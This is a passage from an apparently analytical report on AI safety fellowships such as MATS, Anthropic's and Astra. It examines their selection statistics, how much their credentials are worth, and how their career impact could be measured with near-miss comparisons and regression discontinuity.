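A better check would be to ask an adviser's former students how much freedom they had. This would take a few emails and expose some of the empty promises.

Abolishing the rule would probably do little for the students the critic has in mind, because every PhD student needs an adviser, whether or not a funder asks about it, and departments would still judge theses by their usual standards. The critic is really objecting to funding this kind of research through PhDs at all. A funder could pay for exploratory work outside universities, but the researcher would then finish without a PhD, the credential that mainstream machine learning respects most.

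## How did short safety fellowships become a credential?

A short safety fellowship is a quicker way into the field than a PhD, and it doesn't require a sympathetic professor. Participants spend weeks or months on a research project under a mentor, who often works at an AI company or a safety organisation. Credentials are an explicit part of MATS's mission, which its job advertisement *Program Talent Manager* (2026) describes as solving the field's shortage of talent "through training, credentials, and community".

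### How MATS chooses and trains its fellows

According to MATS, applicants for its winter 2027 programme first completed a general form and a 20-minute reasoning test, and named two referees. Those who wanted to run experiments on AI systems, the most popular kind of project, then took one or two tests of programming and research judgement. The programming test took three to five hours. Applicants who passed ranked the mentors they wanted to work with. The mentors interviewed candidates or set them further tasks, then ranked them, and MATS used both sets of rankings to decide who got an offer.

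The latest complete numbers are for summer 2026. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 2,203 applicants. A language model rejected about 10% for clearly missing the minimum standard and graded the rest, and 804 reached the mentors. The mentors ranked 189 people, and MATS made offers to 126, or 5.7% of applicants. MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* records 108 acceptances, 40 of them from people who got their first-choice mentor. MATS's *Summer 2026* says the program planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, its largest cohort so far. Some of the 63 people on the waiting list may therefore have got in later.

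MATS fellows work full time for about 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, with a mentor and a research manager. They can then apply to stay for another 6–12 months, and MATS accepts more than 80% of those who do, based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of their work so far. MATS estimates that about three-quarters of all fellows stay on. Most fellows therefore spend roughly nine to fifteen months in the program, and by the end their mentor has seen a lot of their work.

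### Three rivals

Anthropic and OpenAI now run fellowships of their own. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs the Astra Fellowship.

| Programme | Length | Stipend | Compute | Applicants | Places | Stated criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks, plus optional 6–12 months | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals | up to $16,000 a month | 2,203 | 126 offers | commitment to reducing AI risk, familiarity with it, research ability |
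| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | $3,850 a week | about $15,000 a month | – | over 200 since early 2025 | ability to carry out research; no PhD, papers or machine-learning experience needed |
| Astra | 5 months | $8,400 a month | about $15,000 a month | – | – | for the strategy stream, strong familiarity with catastrophic AI risks |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | just under 5 months | $3,850 a week | about $15,000 a month | – | – | research ability and technical judgement over academic credentials |

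The MATS applicant and offer numbers are for summer 2026, and its other terms are for winter 2027. Its compute limit applies to technical projects, and other projects get up to half as much. Anthropic's latest call gives its programme's length, compute and criteria, while the stipend is the one Anthropic advertised for cohorts starting in May and July 2026. The Astra terms come from Constellation, the forum announcement *Astra Fellowship* and Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*. OpenAI (2026) announced its programme's dates, but the stipend and compute figures come from the news aggregator Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research*.

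The two companies pay fellows at an annual rate of about $200,000. MATS pays at a rate of $76,800, over 50% more than Epoch AI's $50,000 figure for a typical postdoc, before counting free housing. Taking a fellowship therefore means a much smaller financial sacrifice than taking a university job, though the money lasts only a few months. Fellows are also cheap for Anthropic, which pays them 57% of the lowest salary it advertised for alignment researchers in March 2026 and can watch them work for four months before deciding whether to hire them.

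Anthropic planned a pilot of 10–15 fellows for early 2025, and more than 200 people have now taken part in its fellowship programme. Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined the company full time. Constellation runs Astra and also handles applications and interviews for Anthropic's programme, so the two programmes don't select fellows fully independently.

### Criticism of OpenAI's fellowship

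OpenAI announced its fellowship on 6 April 2026 as a pilot for outside researchers. Hours earlier, *The New Yorker* had published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They reported that OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and its AGI-readiness team, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for human-level AI. They also reported that OpenAI no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its US tax filings. Farrow pointed out the timing on social media, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*.

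The magazine's journalists asked to speak to OpenAI's researchers on existential safety. A representative replied, "What do you mean by existential safety? That's not, like, a thing." This reply doesn't address the later complaint about the fellowship's timing.

The timing alone is weak evidence of a motive. OpenAI can't have designed a five-month programme in a few hours, but it knew that the journalists were working on a story and could have timed the announcement in response. The programme's limits matter more. According to Particle.news, fellows get no access to OpenAI's internal systems, so they can't examine an unreleased model or object to its release as an internal team could. OpenAI did continue to recruit in-house safety researchers, including for posts it advertised that August, and the fellowship can add to their work but can't replace an internal team.

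### What employers learn from a fellowship

In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. They put the most weight on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a trusted colleague, which they found more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Few organisations have senior staff to spare for supervision, so they want to know before hiring whether a candidate can work independently.

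A fellowship gives an employer the results of a long selection process and a mentor's account of several months' work. Teichman's interviews suggest that the mentor's account is more useful. Data from earlier cohorts also suggest this. MATS (2026) compared fellows' applications with their mentors' later ratings and found that the applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort.

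Scores on a coding test called CodeSignal were even worse at predicting mentors' ratings, with almost no correlation among the people admitted. The scores did predict admission fairly well. In three cohorts, a randomly chosen successful applicant had a 70–78% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen unsuccessful one.

The coding test might still separate strong from weak candidates in the whole applicant pool. Mentors rated only the people who got in, and those admitted with poor coding scores probably had other strengths, which would hide any advantage good coders had. But the test would have been little help to an employer choosing between two fellows.

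Some employers would like less research and more screening, and suggested four-week trials, which could assess four or five times as many people. Others said that even three months was often too short to tell who could work without close supervision. MATS has an interest in finding that employers need fellowships, and it chose the organisations Teichman interviewed. But it also published these complaints about the programme's length, which makes the findings more believable.

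A fellowship credential by itself is probably most useful outside the safety community. A safety organisation can ask a mentor it knows about a fellow, but an employer elsewhere in machine learning may never have heard of the mentor and would then have to rely on the programme's name and reputation for selectivity.

### Acceptance rates can mislead

A low acceptance rate alone evidently doesn't make a programme prestigious. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) cites their own unpublished research showing that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS accepts about twice that share, yet Żurek calls it "quite prestigious" and thinks it may place people in jobs better than most.

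Such rates also exaggerate how hard it is to enter the field, because they count applications and one person can send several. Suppose 15,000 people each apply to five programmes with 2,250 places between them. The programmes receive 75,000 applications and accept 3% of them, but if nobody takes two places, 15% of the people get in. Some also try the same programme again. In summer 2026, 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants had applied to MATS before, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*

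Żurek reports that many programmes accept fewer people than they have room for. That may protect a programme's reputation, but it turns away able applicants if the selectors are often wrong. Reviewers with thousands of applications have little time for each, and even the best assessments predict job performance only moderately well. Żurek suggests that programmes tell people when they just missed a place, and that other programmes let those people skip the first round. This would keep some able people from dropping out because of one unlucky result.

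### Why reputation favours older, larger programmes

Someone outside AI safety can judge an established programme much more easily than a new one. MATS has 631 alumni and more than 215 publications with 17,000 citations. A student can look up where former fellows work, and a sceptical adviser can read their papers. A new programme with 15 fellows may have equally good mentors, but it has no comparable record to check.

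People who want a recognised credential have good reason to apply to an older fellowship programme. A new one is more likely to attract people who already know the organisers or care enough about the subject to take a chance. The older programme then has more applicants to choose from, and if it chooses well, its fellows' success adds to its reputation, as in the Matthew effect but for programmes instead of people.

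The growth in applications to MATS fits this explanation, though rising interest in AI would also produce it. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* records 1,184 completed applications for the sixth cohort, a dip to 878, and then 2,210 for the tenth. The 87% rise from the sixth cohort to the tenth is far smaller than the twentyfold growth over three years that Celia Ford reported in Transformer. If her figure is right, most of the growth must have happened before the sixth cohort.

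A company can skip much of this slow process by putting its own name on a fellowship. Engineering students had already heard of Anthropic, and its programme grew from a pilot to more than 200 participants in under two years.

Even an established fellowship hasn't always made up for a lack of other credentials. MATS reported that, at the end of its winter 2023–24 programme, over 60% of participants still found their publication record an obstacle. When MATS reviewed its spring 2024 extension, it found no clear case of a participant who had planned to join a leading AI company and had done so, though most had hoped to join one.

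### When many people hold the credential

Żurek expects 2,000–2,500 people to graduate from technical research fellowships in 2026. MATS advertises more than 250 places a year, about a tenth of that total. It added an autumn cohort in 2026, bringing it to three programmes a year. At 250 places a year, it would double its number of alumni in about two and a half years.

Mentors' ratings show no sign that MATS's expansion has weakened the credential by lowering fellows' average ability. In every cohort from the sixth to the ninth, the average rating was between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, and mentors rated about 25–35% of fellows as high quality. This is only mildly reassuring, because mentors may judge fellows against each other and unknowingly adjust their standards. The ratings also don't cover the much larger tenth cohort.

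A credential can lose value as more people get it, even if its holders are as able as ever. If five of 100 job applicants have done a fellowship, an employer can interview those five first. If 60 have, the employer needs another way to choose among them, and the other 40 look worse for not having one. The fellowship has then become an entry requirement, and people who would have been good researchers anyway spend months getting one just to keep up.

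Some evidence suggests that fellowships have started to build on one another. For people who want to strengthen their applications, MATS recommends research programmes such as SPAR or technical boot camps such as ARENA. In Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a dataset of more than 600 alumni, 13 people had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA. Some of them may simply have been learning in stages, taking an introductory programme before an advanced one.

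With so many graduates, employers will probably look more closely at which programme someone attended, who the mentor was and what the mentor thought. Teichman's interviewees wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow's research judgement, speed, communication and independence. This would help an excellent fellow whose mentor is little known. But the evaluations might become inflated, like professors' references, because mentors want their fellows to find jobs. Mentors who recommend people to the same few employers every year have more to lose by exaggerating, so their evaluations may stay accurate for longer.

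### Mainstream students or people already committed?

MATS says it wants people who are "genuinely committed" to reducing AI risks and already familiar with the arguments about them. It welcomes technical researchers with no machine-learning experience, and says it looks for people whom traditional routes might overlook. A typical mainstream machine-learning student has almost the opposite profile, with machine-learning experience but perhaps little prior thought about catastrophic risk.

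The applicants' referees nevertheless suggest that MATS reaches well into university machine-learning departments. In summer 2026, 772 of its applicants named an academic in AI or machine learning, and only 250 named someone at an AI safety organisation, according to MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* Having a safety referee went with better odds, since mentors ranked 19.6% of these applicants and 11.3% of those with a machine-learning academic. But the second group was so much larger that it made up 46% of everyone the mentors ranked, compared with 26% for the first. (A few applicants may be in both groups, because each could name two referees.)

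A student with a reference from a machine-learning professor may already know about safety, because the professor may work on it too or the student may have been reading about it for years. MATS asked applicants about their earlier safety courses, programmes and jobs, and the number of kinds of experience they listed barely predicted whether mentors ranked them. An applicant whom mentors ranked had about a 52.5% chance of having listed more kinds of experience than an applicant they didn't rank, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

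Applicants' opinions better predicted whether mentors would rank them. MATS asked applicants to put several AI risks in order and scored how closely their answers matched its own. Mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants in the fifth with the closest match and only 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth, according to MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* Most of that gap arose before mentors saw the applications. A newcomer can learn the expected order in a few weeks of reading, so a close match doesn't show long commitment. But the programme mostly admits people who already see the problem much as MATS does.

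The scoring of research experience also favours people whose work is close to safety. For projects that involve experiments, MATS calculated

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills.

It first multiplied the research mark by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the mentor's work, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area, and by 0.60 if it was in a distant one. An applicant with 80 out of 100 for everything would therefore score 80, 74 or 64. The rule is reasonable for a 12-week project, which leaves little time to learn a new subject, but it works against a programme that wants to bring in new talent from the rest of machine learning.

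The data on applicants' degrees are less clear. Between the sixth and ninth cohorts, the share at doctoral level rose from 20% to 28%, while the share with a bachelor's degree fell from 44% to 35%. MATS nonetheless concludes that applicants are becoming slightly less formally qualified. Its figure of 8% at doctoral level for the tenth cohort would support that, but the shares for that cohort add up to only 75%, so the figure is unreliable. All these numbers describe applicants, not the people MATS accepted.

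MATS already has the data to answer the question more directly. It could count how many of the people its mentors ranked had a machine-learning professor as a referee and no earlier safety experience.

Anthropic's programme may reach further into the mainstream. Its pilot mainly targeted mid-career technical professionals, and the company said it was as interested in people new to safety as in those with experience. In September 2026, the University of Southern California's engineering careers office advertised the programme to students. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists strong Python programming as the main technical requirement, along with an interest in Anthropic's mission. It also lists five tracks, including one on reinforcement learning and one on the performance of machine-learning systems, which are usually capabilities subjects. A student may therefore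 be able to gain the prestige of an Anthropic fellowship without choosing safety research.

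## Do fellowships change where people end up working?

Fellowship programmes publish how many of their alumni work in AI safety, and the numbers are high. None of the main programmes seems to have published how many would be working in the field without the fellowship. That number would show whether a programme changes people's careers or mostly picks people who were already heading towards AI safety.

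### What the programmes report

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, the last of which ran in summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned system could do). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS adds these together and reports that 78% were working on alignment.

Seventy-two alumni (46%) replied to the survey, and about 85 didn't. The true share doing alignment work could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those 85 were, to 90%, if all of them were. It is probably below the 78% found among respondents, because people who have left a field have less reason to fill in its surveys.

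MATS reported a similar figure when it invited applications for summer 2026. It had trained 446 fellows by then, and it said about 80% of alumni worked directly in "AI safety/security" and around 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups. The new category probably covers more jobs than "alignment" did, so the two percentages don't show that the rate has held steady.

Chris Clay's dataset also gives a figure of about 80%. He looked up 647 people from nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS, and found that most of those still in safety worked at non-profits. He regards the 80% as a rough guide because he produced it quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of what counted as safety work. The dataset includes some people who were still in a fellowship, and it covers only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, whom he estimates at a third to a half of all alumni. People who now work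 on something else may well have removed the fellowship from their profiles, so the dataset is likely to miss the same kind of people as the survey. This makes the agreement between the two weaker evidence for the figure.

Anthropic reports that over 35% of its past fellows joined the company, where they work on AI safety. In a job advertisement, it says that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts "received a full-time offer". These figures may cover different cohorts, so they can't show how many people turned an offer down. The early percentages also depend on very few people, because in a pilot of the size Anthropic planned, each fellow counts for seven to ten percentage points. Anthropic both trains and hires these fellows, so its hiring rate mainly shows how often a long trial leads to a job. Some of those it hired might have got the same job by applying directly.

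Other programmes give no rate. ERA, a research fellowship, has supported more than 200 people, but its *Alumni outcomes* consists of testimonials and a list of 27 alumni at places such as the UK AI Security Institute. One former fellow thinks it "highly likely" that they would not have their current position without ERA. That may be true, but readers can't tell what the other 170 or so fellows are doing.

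### From outcome to effect

Suppose that 80% of a programme's 120 fellows enter AI safety, as do 70% of the applicants it only just rejected. If the two groups were equally promising, the programme's effect is 10 percentage points. It could report 96 careers in safety, but 84 of those people would have entered anyway and only 12 entered because of the fellowship. If only 40% of those rejected applicants had entered, the programme would publish the same 80% figure, but 48 of the 96 careers would be due to the fellowship.

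MATS tried to measure this difference by asking alumni what would have happened without it. MATS reports that 78% said a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened otherwise. "Possibly" is a weak claim, and the most common kind of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong. Among alumni who had got past a first job interview, only 8% said MATS had contributed nothing to their progress. But MATS could have helped people with interviews even if they were already heading for safety jobs before they applied to the program.

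A few answers describe a change of direction. One person wrote that without MATS they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research, and wasn't sure whether the change was for the better. Another said they would probably be less committed to a safety career without the community they found there. These answers are believable, but people can't easily know what they would have done without the fellowship.

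The survey also found that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. An evaluation specialist who later audited the field's programmes thought this might be the survey's most important result. She argued that people willing to do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have gone into alignment anyway, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects people and reporting that as the programme's effect.

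The 30% figure is good evidence that those alumni weren't attracted by the money, but weaker evidence that MATS didn't change their careers. Someone might offer to work unpaid because they saw no other way to get a mentor, and the programme could then matter a great deal to them. The alumni also answered after the programme, when they knew how useful it had been. To find out whether it changed careers, MATS would need to know what equally keen applicants did after it turned them down.

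A programme can at least record which participants already work in the field. The organisers of an early alignment course in Cambridge used application forms to estimate that only 18 of the 342 people they accepted were already working on AI safety. They can therefore exclude those people when they count how many participants later entered the field. Some of the other 324 might have entered without the course, since interest in AI was growing and they had all chosen to apply, so the count wouldn't show how many entered because of it.

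A fellowship is more likely to have a large effect if it recruits people who know little about the field. Impact Academy designed its Future Academy, a more general career programme, for promising people with at most moderate knowledge of effective altruism, and 40% of participants came from Southern and Eastern Europe. Many of them would probably have taken longer to hear about such careers on their own. MATS mostly admits people who already share its view of AI risk, so it has more reason to check what its rejected applicants go on to do.

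### An audit of 17 programmes

The same evaluator's audit, published in 2026, covered 17 programmes, including MATS, Anthropic's fellowship, Astra, ERA and BlueDot. She used AI to find each programme's claims about its results, then checked every figure against the live page.

None of the 17 programs had published results for a comparison group, whether rejected applicants, matched outsiders or people assigned by lottery. None had specified its outcome measures before a cohort began. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave a full cost per outcome.

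She also found that some of the highest figures appeared only in promotional material. LASR Labs, a London research programme, said in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni were working in AI safety or security. The Talos Network, which prepares people for policy careers, gave its figure of 70% (58 of 83 people) in an appeal for donations. BlueDot said that 25% of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, but didn't define such a role or give the number of graduates.

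The audit measured what programmes had published, which may be less than what they know. In the discussion that followed, Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS several times in great detail and never published its findings. He expected it had done the same for its other large grantees. These investigations may have given the funder good reasons for its grants, but applicants, other donors and rival programmes can't learn from them. Readers also can't check whether the funder compared fellows with people who weren't fellows. A funder choosing among grants may not need a precise estimate of any one programme's effect.

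Kidd at first suggested that a review by Coefficient Giving might be better than an independent one, because the funder employs many of the people who know enough about AI safety to judge the work. He later agreed that an independent review by a capable team would be preferable, but thought such a team would be hard to hire. However, finding out whether someone has a job in AI safety takes much less expertise than judging whether a research agenda is any good.

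The audit prompted one programme to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used in a funding application. The programme, ML4Good, runs free eight-day boot camps and wasn't among the 17. By its own account, the assessment included a response rate, an adjustment for people who didn't respond, a full cost per outcome and a list of caveats. It had no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim to include one for its next cohort. ML4Good had already done most of the work, so it seems to have lacked a reason to publish it before the audit.

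### An outside assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small research teams under a mentor. It is the only programme in the audit that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The auditor noted that the camp had a small budget, while less open programmes had raised much more money. Kidd said the camp needed an outside assessment because it had struggled to raise money, and that better-funded programmes did not need one.

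Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, by Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin, appeared in January 2024. Two of Arb's directors, including Yagudin, had attended the camp, though Holton investigated independently. He examined the publications of 101 participants in three online camps and surveyed alumni.

| Measure | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First AI safety publication after the camp, not counting camp projects | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
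| The same, without people who already had research experience in AI or a related field | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| The same, if the camp was pivotal for nobody who didn't respond | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

All four estimates are for the same programme, but the highest is thirteen times the lowest. Holton preferred the 7.9% figure and estimated, with 70% confidence, that the camp turns 5–10% of participants into safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. If a camp of 100 people costs between $60,000 and $300,000, each extra researcher costs between $6,000 and $60,000. Arb Research gave $12,000–30,000 as its main range.

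The 7.9% is still a before-and-after count. Many people who join a research camp early in their careers would have published within a few years anyway, possibly including some of the eight. But the count also misses anyone who became a safety engineer and published nothing.

The filter that reduced 21 people to eight removed those with earlier research experience in AI, on the reasonable assumption that many of them would have published on safety anyway. But it would also remove any experienced machine-learning researcher who switched to safety because of the camp. The 7.9% figure is therefore almost useless for judging whether the camp attracted established machine-learning talent.

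Holton had expected nearly all participants to be on their way into safety already, but found several clear cases of people who had changed course. His surprise is modest evidence that such programmes do more than select people already heading into the field, because he formed the expectation before looking at the data.

### Comparing people on either side of the line

A near-miss comparison uses people a programme narrowly rejected to estimate what would have happened to those it narrowly accepted if they had missed out. Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt (2018) made this comparison in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, a study of early-career grants in the Netherlands. They had reviewers' scores for every applicant, which showed who was close to the funding line.

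Over the next eight years, applicants who narrowly won the first grant received more than twice as much further research money as those who narrowly missed it, a difference of about €180,000. Bol and colleagues found no evidence that this was because of what the winners achieved with the grant, so winning seems to have been an advantage in itself. Part of the gap also arose because those who missed out applied for the next grant less often.

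A fellowship could run the same comparison on its own applicants. It would look up where people just above and just below its line were working 18 months after the decision, using public profiles and conference papers. People just above the line will still be slightly stronger on average, and regression discontinuity corrects for that. It estimates how the chance of entering the field changes with an applicant's score, and then looks for a jump at the cut-off. The simplest version is

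P = a + τD + b(S − c) + gD(S − c),

where P is the probability of working in safety later, S is the applicant's score, c is the cut-off, and D is 1 for people the programme accepted and 0 for everyone else. The slope is b below the cut-off and b + g above it. The effect of the programme at the cut-off is τ.

Suppose the cut-off is 70, and a researcher compares people who scored 65–70 with people who scored 70–75. The average scores are 67.5 and 72.5. If 60% of the first group and 75% of the second later work in safety, the raw gap is 15 percentage points. If the chance of entering the field is one percentage point higher for each extra point scored, the difference in ability accounts for five of those percentage points and the programme for the other 10.

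This method works best when the exact position of the acceptance cutoff is fairly arbitrary, and some evidence suggests that it is. A senior researcher compared initial ratings of 60 junior safety researchers with later impressions. The average rating had barely changed, but individual ratings typically shifted by more than a point on a ten-point scale, and one of the two people who did best had initially been rated "below average". Ratings that change this much can't reliably separate the last person accepted from the first person rejected.

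Not every programme fills a fixed number of places. Someone who has worked with ML4Good said that a programme might admit everyone above an absolute standard, so that 15 people get in even if there is room for 25. The cut-off then doesn't depend on how many people applied. The same person still expected little difference between the 15th and 16th candidates, who are the ones the method compares.

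In *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (2018), Juanita González-Uribe and Michael Leatherbee used regression discontinuity to study Start-Up Chile, a competitive programme that resembles a fellowship. The programme gives selected companies money and office space, and gives some of them business training as well. They found that all three together improved companies' performance, but found no evidence that money and space alone did. Companies that got only money and space had still won a competitive place, so the honour of being chosen doesn't seem to have done much by itself. In a safety fellowship, the equivalent of the training would be mentorship, and MATS alumni rated mentorship and their peers as the most valuable parts of MATS.

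### How many applicants would a study need?

Small cohorts are the main practical problem. Suppose 50% of near misses enter the field and a fellowship raises that to 70%. A simple comparison of two equal groups, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3] / 0.2² ≈ 90

people in each group. A rise from 70% to 80% is half as large and takes about 290 people per group.

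Regression discontinuity needs more people because it has to estimate both the slope and the jump from the same data. If scores are spread evenly on each side of the cut-off, it needs about four times as many, or roughly 360 per group for the larger effect and 1,160 for the smaller. No single cohort is nearly that large.

MATS could still learn something by comparing the 126 people who got offers in summer 2026 with the 63 on the waiting list. This would give about a 76% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70%, and a second round of the same size would raise that chance above 95%. But it would probably make the programme look better than it is, because the 126 include MATS's strongest applicants as well as its borderline ones. It would be fairer to compare the last person each mentor accepted with the first person the same mentor left on the waiting list, though this would need more rounds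 to reach the same numbers.

The comparison should also keep everyone in the group MATS first assigned them to. Some of the 18 people who declined offers may have found a better job in safety, and leaving them out would understate how well the people with offers did. For the same reason, people who later got in from the waiting list should still be counted with the waiting list. This makes the measured effect smaller, but it prevents people's later choices from distorting the comparison.

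Small programmes would have to pool their data and use the same definition of a safety job. They would also need consent from past applicants or another legal basis, because they collected the scores for admissions, not to study careers. A programme that ran the analysis privately could publish the result only if it was flattering. To prevent this, it could publish its definitions and method before looking at the outcomes, and have someone who doesn't know which applicants got in decide which jobs count as safety jobs.

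### Acceleration, mentors and exceptional fellows

Kidd's main reply to the audit was that MATS exists to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, even if some would have ended up there anyway. That is a legitimate aim, but a careless study could miss the programme's success at it. If fellows find a safety job six months after the admissions decision, and equally able applicants who were narrowly rejected take a year, a researcher who checks both groups after 18 months will find no difference, even though the programme gained half a year of work from each fellow. Checking after six months and again after a year would show the gain.

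In the 2024 survey, only 10% of alumni said MATS had sped up a publication by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Those figures cover only papers and posts, and MATS could have sped up entry to a first job by more. The auditor pointed out that first-job dates are often public, so a near-miss comparison could measure Kidd's preferred outcome directly.

Kidd also argued against a commenter's suggestion that MATS run a randomised trial by choosing at random among its best applicants for one round. He said that mentors are volunteers and MATS's "main client", that the best of them want only the best fellows, and that strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows. He thinks human-level AI may be only a few years away, so a round with slightly weaker fellows could do lasting harm by wasting mentors' time. This is a reasonable objection to a lottery for all 100 or so places.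 It is a weaker objection to a lottery for the last ten, where selectors are least sure of their choices, and it doesn't apply to looking up what past applicants went on to do.

In the same discussion, someone suggested giving people who lost such a lottery a certificate saying they had qualified. The certificate was meant to make the lottery fairer, but it would also help separate two possible benefits of a fellowship, the training and the credential. Winners would get both, while losers would get most of the credential and none of the training. If the losers did nearly as well as the winners, employers would seem to be responding mainly to selection. If the losers did no better than similar people without a certificate, the training would probably matter more.

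The most difficult objection is that a funder can use a near-miss comparison to learn about the 15th person in a cohort of 15, but can learn almost nothing about the best three. The person who had worked with ML4Good estimated that those three often achieve more than the other 12 combined. The auditor answered that outstanding applicants are the most likely to have found a safety job without help, so the programme may change their careers least.

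She is probably right about whether they enter the field, but a programme can also change what such people do there. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and said the company would not exist without MATS. The founders of Timaeus, another research organisation, thought something like their research agenda would have appeared anyway, but that MATS had probably brought it forward by more than a year. One such organisation could be worth more than a 10-point rise in entry among borderline applicants. A comparison of a few hundred people can't reliably measure events this rare, so funders will have to judge them case by case. They still need the near-miss result to decide whether a programme should grow from 60 places to 70.

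### What rejection does to the comparison

Rejection can also change careers. Bol and colleagues found that people who narrowly missed a grant applied less often afterwards, and something similar may happen to rejected fellowship applicants. An alumnus of AI Safety Camp, commenting on Arb Research's assessment, said that the camp's main benefit to him was encouragement, and that rejections hurt people most when they are unsure whether they belong in the field.

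If so, a near-miss comparison overstates a programme's benefit. Suppose 75% of both groups would have entered the field without the programme, but acceptance raises one group to 80% and rejection lowers the other to 70%. The comparison would show a 10-point effect, but half of that would be harm to the people rejected. Rejected applicants also far outnumber accepted ones. MATS turned away about 2,000 people in summer 2026. If rejection made one in 100 of them give up on a safety career, the field would lose about 20 people, while a 10-point benefit for everyone with an offer would add about 13. Many of the 20 might have struggled to find a job in the field anyway, but a selective programme can't assume that its rejections do no harm.

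Rival fellowships bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Applicants whom MATS narrowly rejects may spend the same summer at another programme, and in Clay's dataset 21.5% of people had done more than one fellowship. If those applicants do equally well at the other programme, the comparison shows no effect for MATS, even if fellowships as a whole make a large difference. That result would help a funder decide whether to expand MATS, but not whether to fund fellowships at all.

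The same overlap causes double counting when programmes add up their successes. One person might take a BlueDot course, spend a summer at MATS and then join a research organisation, and all three could count that career as their own. If each divides its budget by the number of careers it claims, it will understate its cost per career.

### Who would have had the job otherwise?

A programme may bring a fellow into AI safety without increasing the number of people in the field. If the fellow takes a job that someone equally good would have filled, the programme has changed who works in safety but not how many people do or how well the work is done, which economists call displacement.

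Displacement can make a near-miss comparison misleading. Suppose 100 fellows and 100 near misses compete for 150 safety jobs. Without the programme, each group would get 75. The fellowship makes fellows more attractive to employers, so they get 80 jobs and the near misses get 70. The comparison gives a 10-percentage-point effect, but 150 people work in safety either way.

The amount of displacement depends on whether safety organisations are short of good applicants or of jobs, and people in the field disagree about this. One fieldbuilder who works on fellowships says organisations compete ruthlessly for a small pool of qualified people. Clay argues in *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* (2025) that research isn't the field's most neglected talent, and that programmes produce too few people who can run organisations or argue for safety in public. Żurek thinks the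 main shortages are of senior mentors, grantmakers and experienced managers.

*New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who had tried hard to join the field and found it difficult. One MATS alumnus had been applying for safety jobs for years and was starting to doubt that being hired would make much difference. Both accounts suggest that many jobs attract plenty of applicants. There could still be a shortage, because an organisation can have 300 applicants and none who can lead a project.

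A fellowship probably displaces fewer other candidates when it produces the kinds of people employers can't find. Founders can create new jobs, which makes the 10% of MATS alumni who have co-founded start-ups disproportionately important. A junior researcher who joins an established team is more likely to have taken a place that a similar person would otherwise have filled.

Fellowships would still have some benefit even if every fellow took a job that someone else would otherwise have got. If the fellow is better than that person, the employer gains the difference. Employers may also save weeks of interviewing because a fellowship has already tested their candidates. But a programme that mainly saves employers time is a recruitment service, and funders should compare its cost with what those employers would pay for one.

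Programmes can learn only from employers whether their fellows displaced other candidates. 80,000 Hours has come closest to measuring this, with a count of 15 people it had recommended to organisations that weren't otherwise considering them. MATS describes its interviews with employers as impressions and not a quantitative study. In future interviews, it could ask managers who had hired a fellow what they would have done if that person hadn't applied. MATS can fairly claim to have made the field larger if most would have left the post empty, but its high placement rates mean much less than they appear to if most would have hired the next candidate and been just as happy.

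## Has mainstream machine learning come to respect safety work?

A fellowship or a prize reaches a few hundred people at most, so the standing of safety research depends mainly on the many thousands of machine-learning researchers who never apply for either. Most who answer surveys say they approve of safety research, and most already said so in 2019, before Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began warning the public about AI. Far more of them now publish on it too, and its share of papers at the main conferences rose from about 1% in 2022 to about 8% in 2026.

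### Approval came early

The group AI Impacts has the longest record of researchers' views on safety work. It surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences, asking how much society should prioritize AI safety research compared with how much it does now. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) asked authors at NeurIPS and ICML a similar question for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

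| Survey | Date | Responses | Response rate | Want safety prioritised more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2016 | – | – | 47% or 49% |
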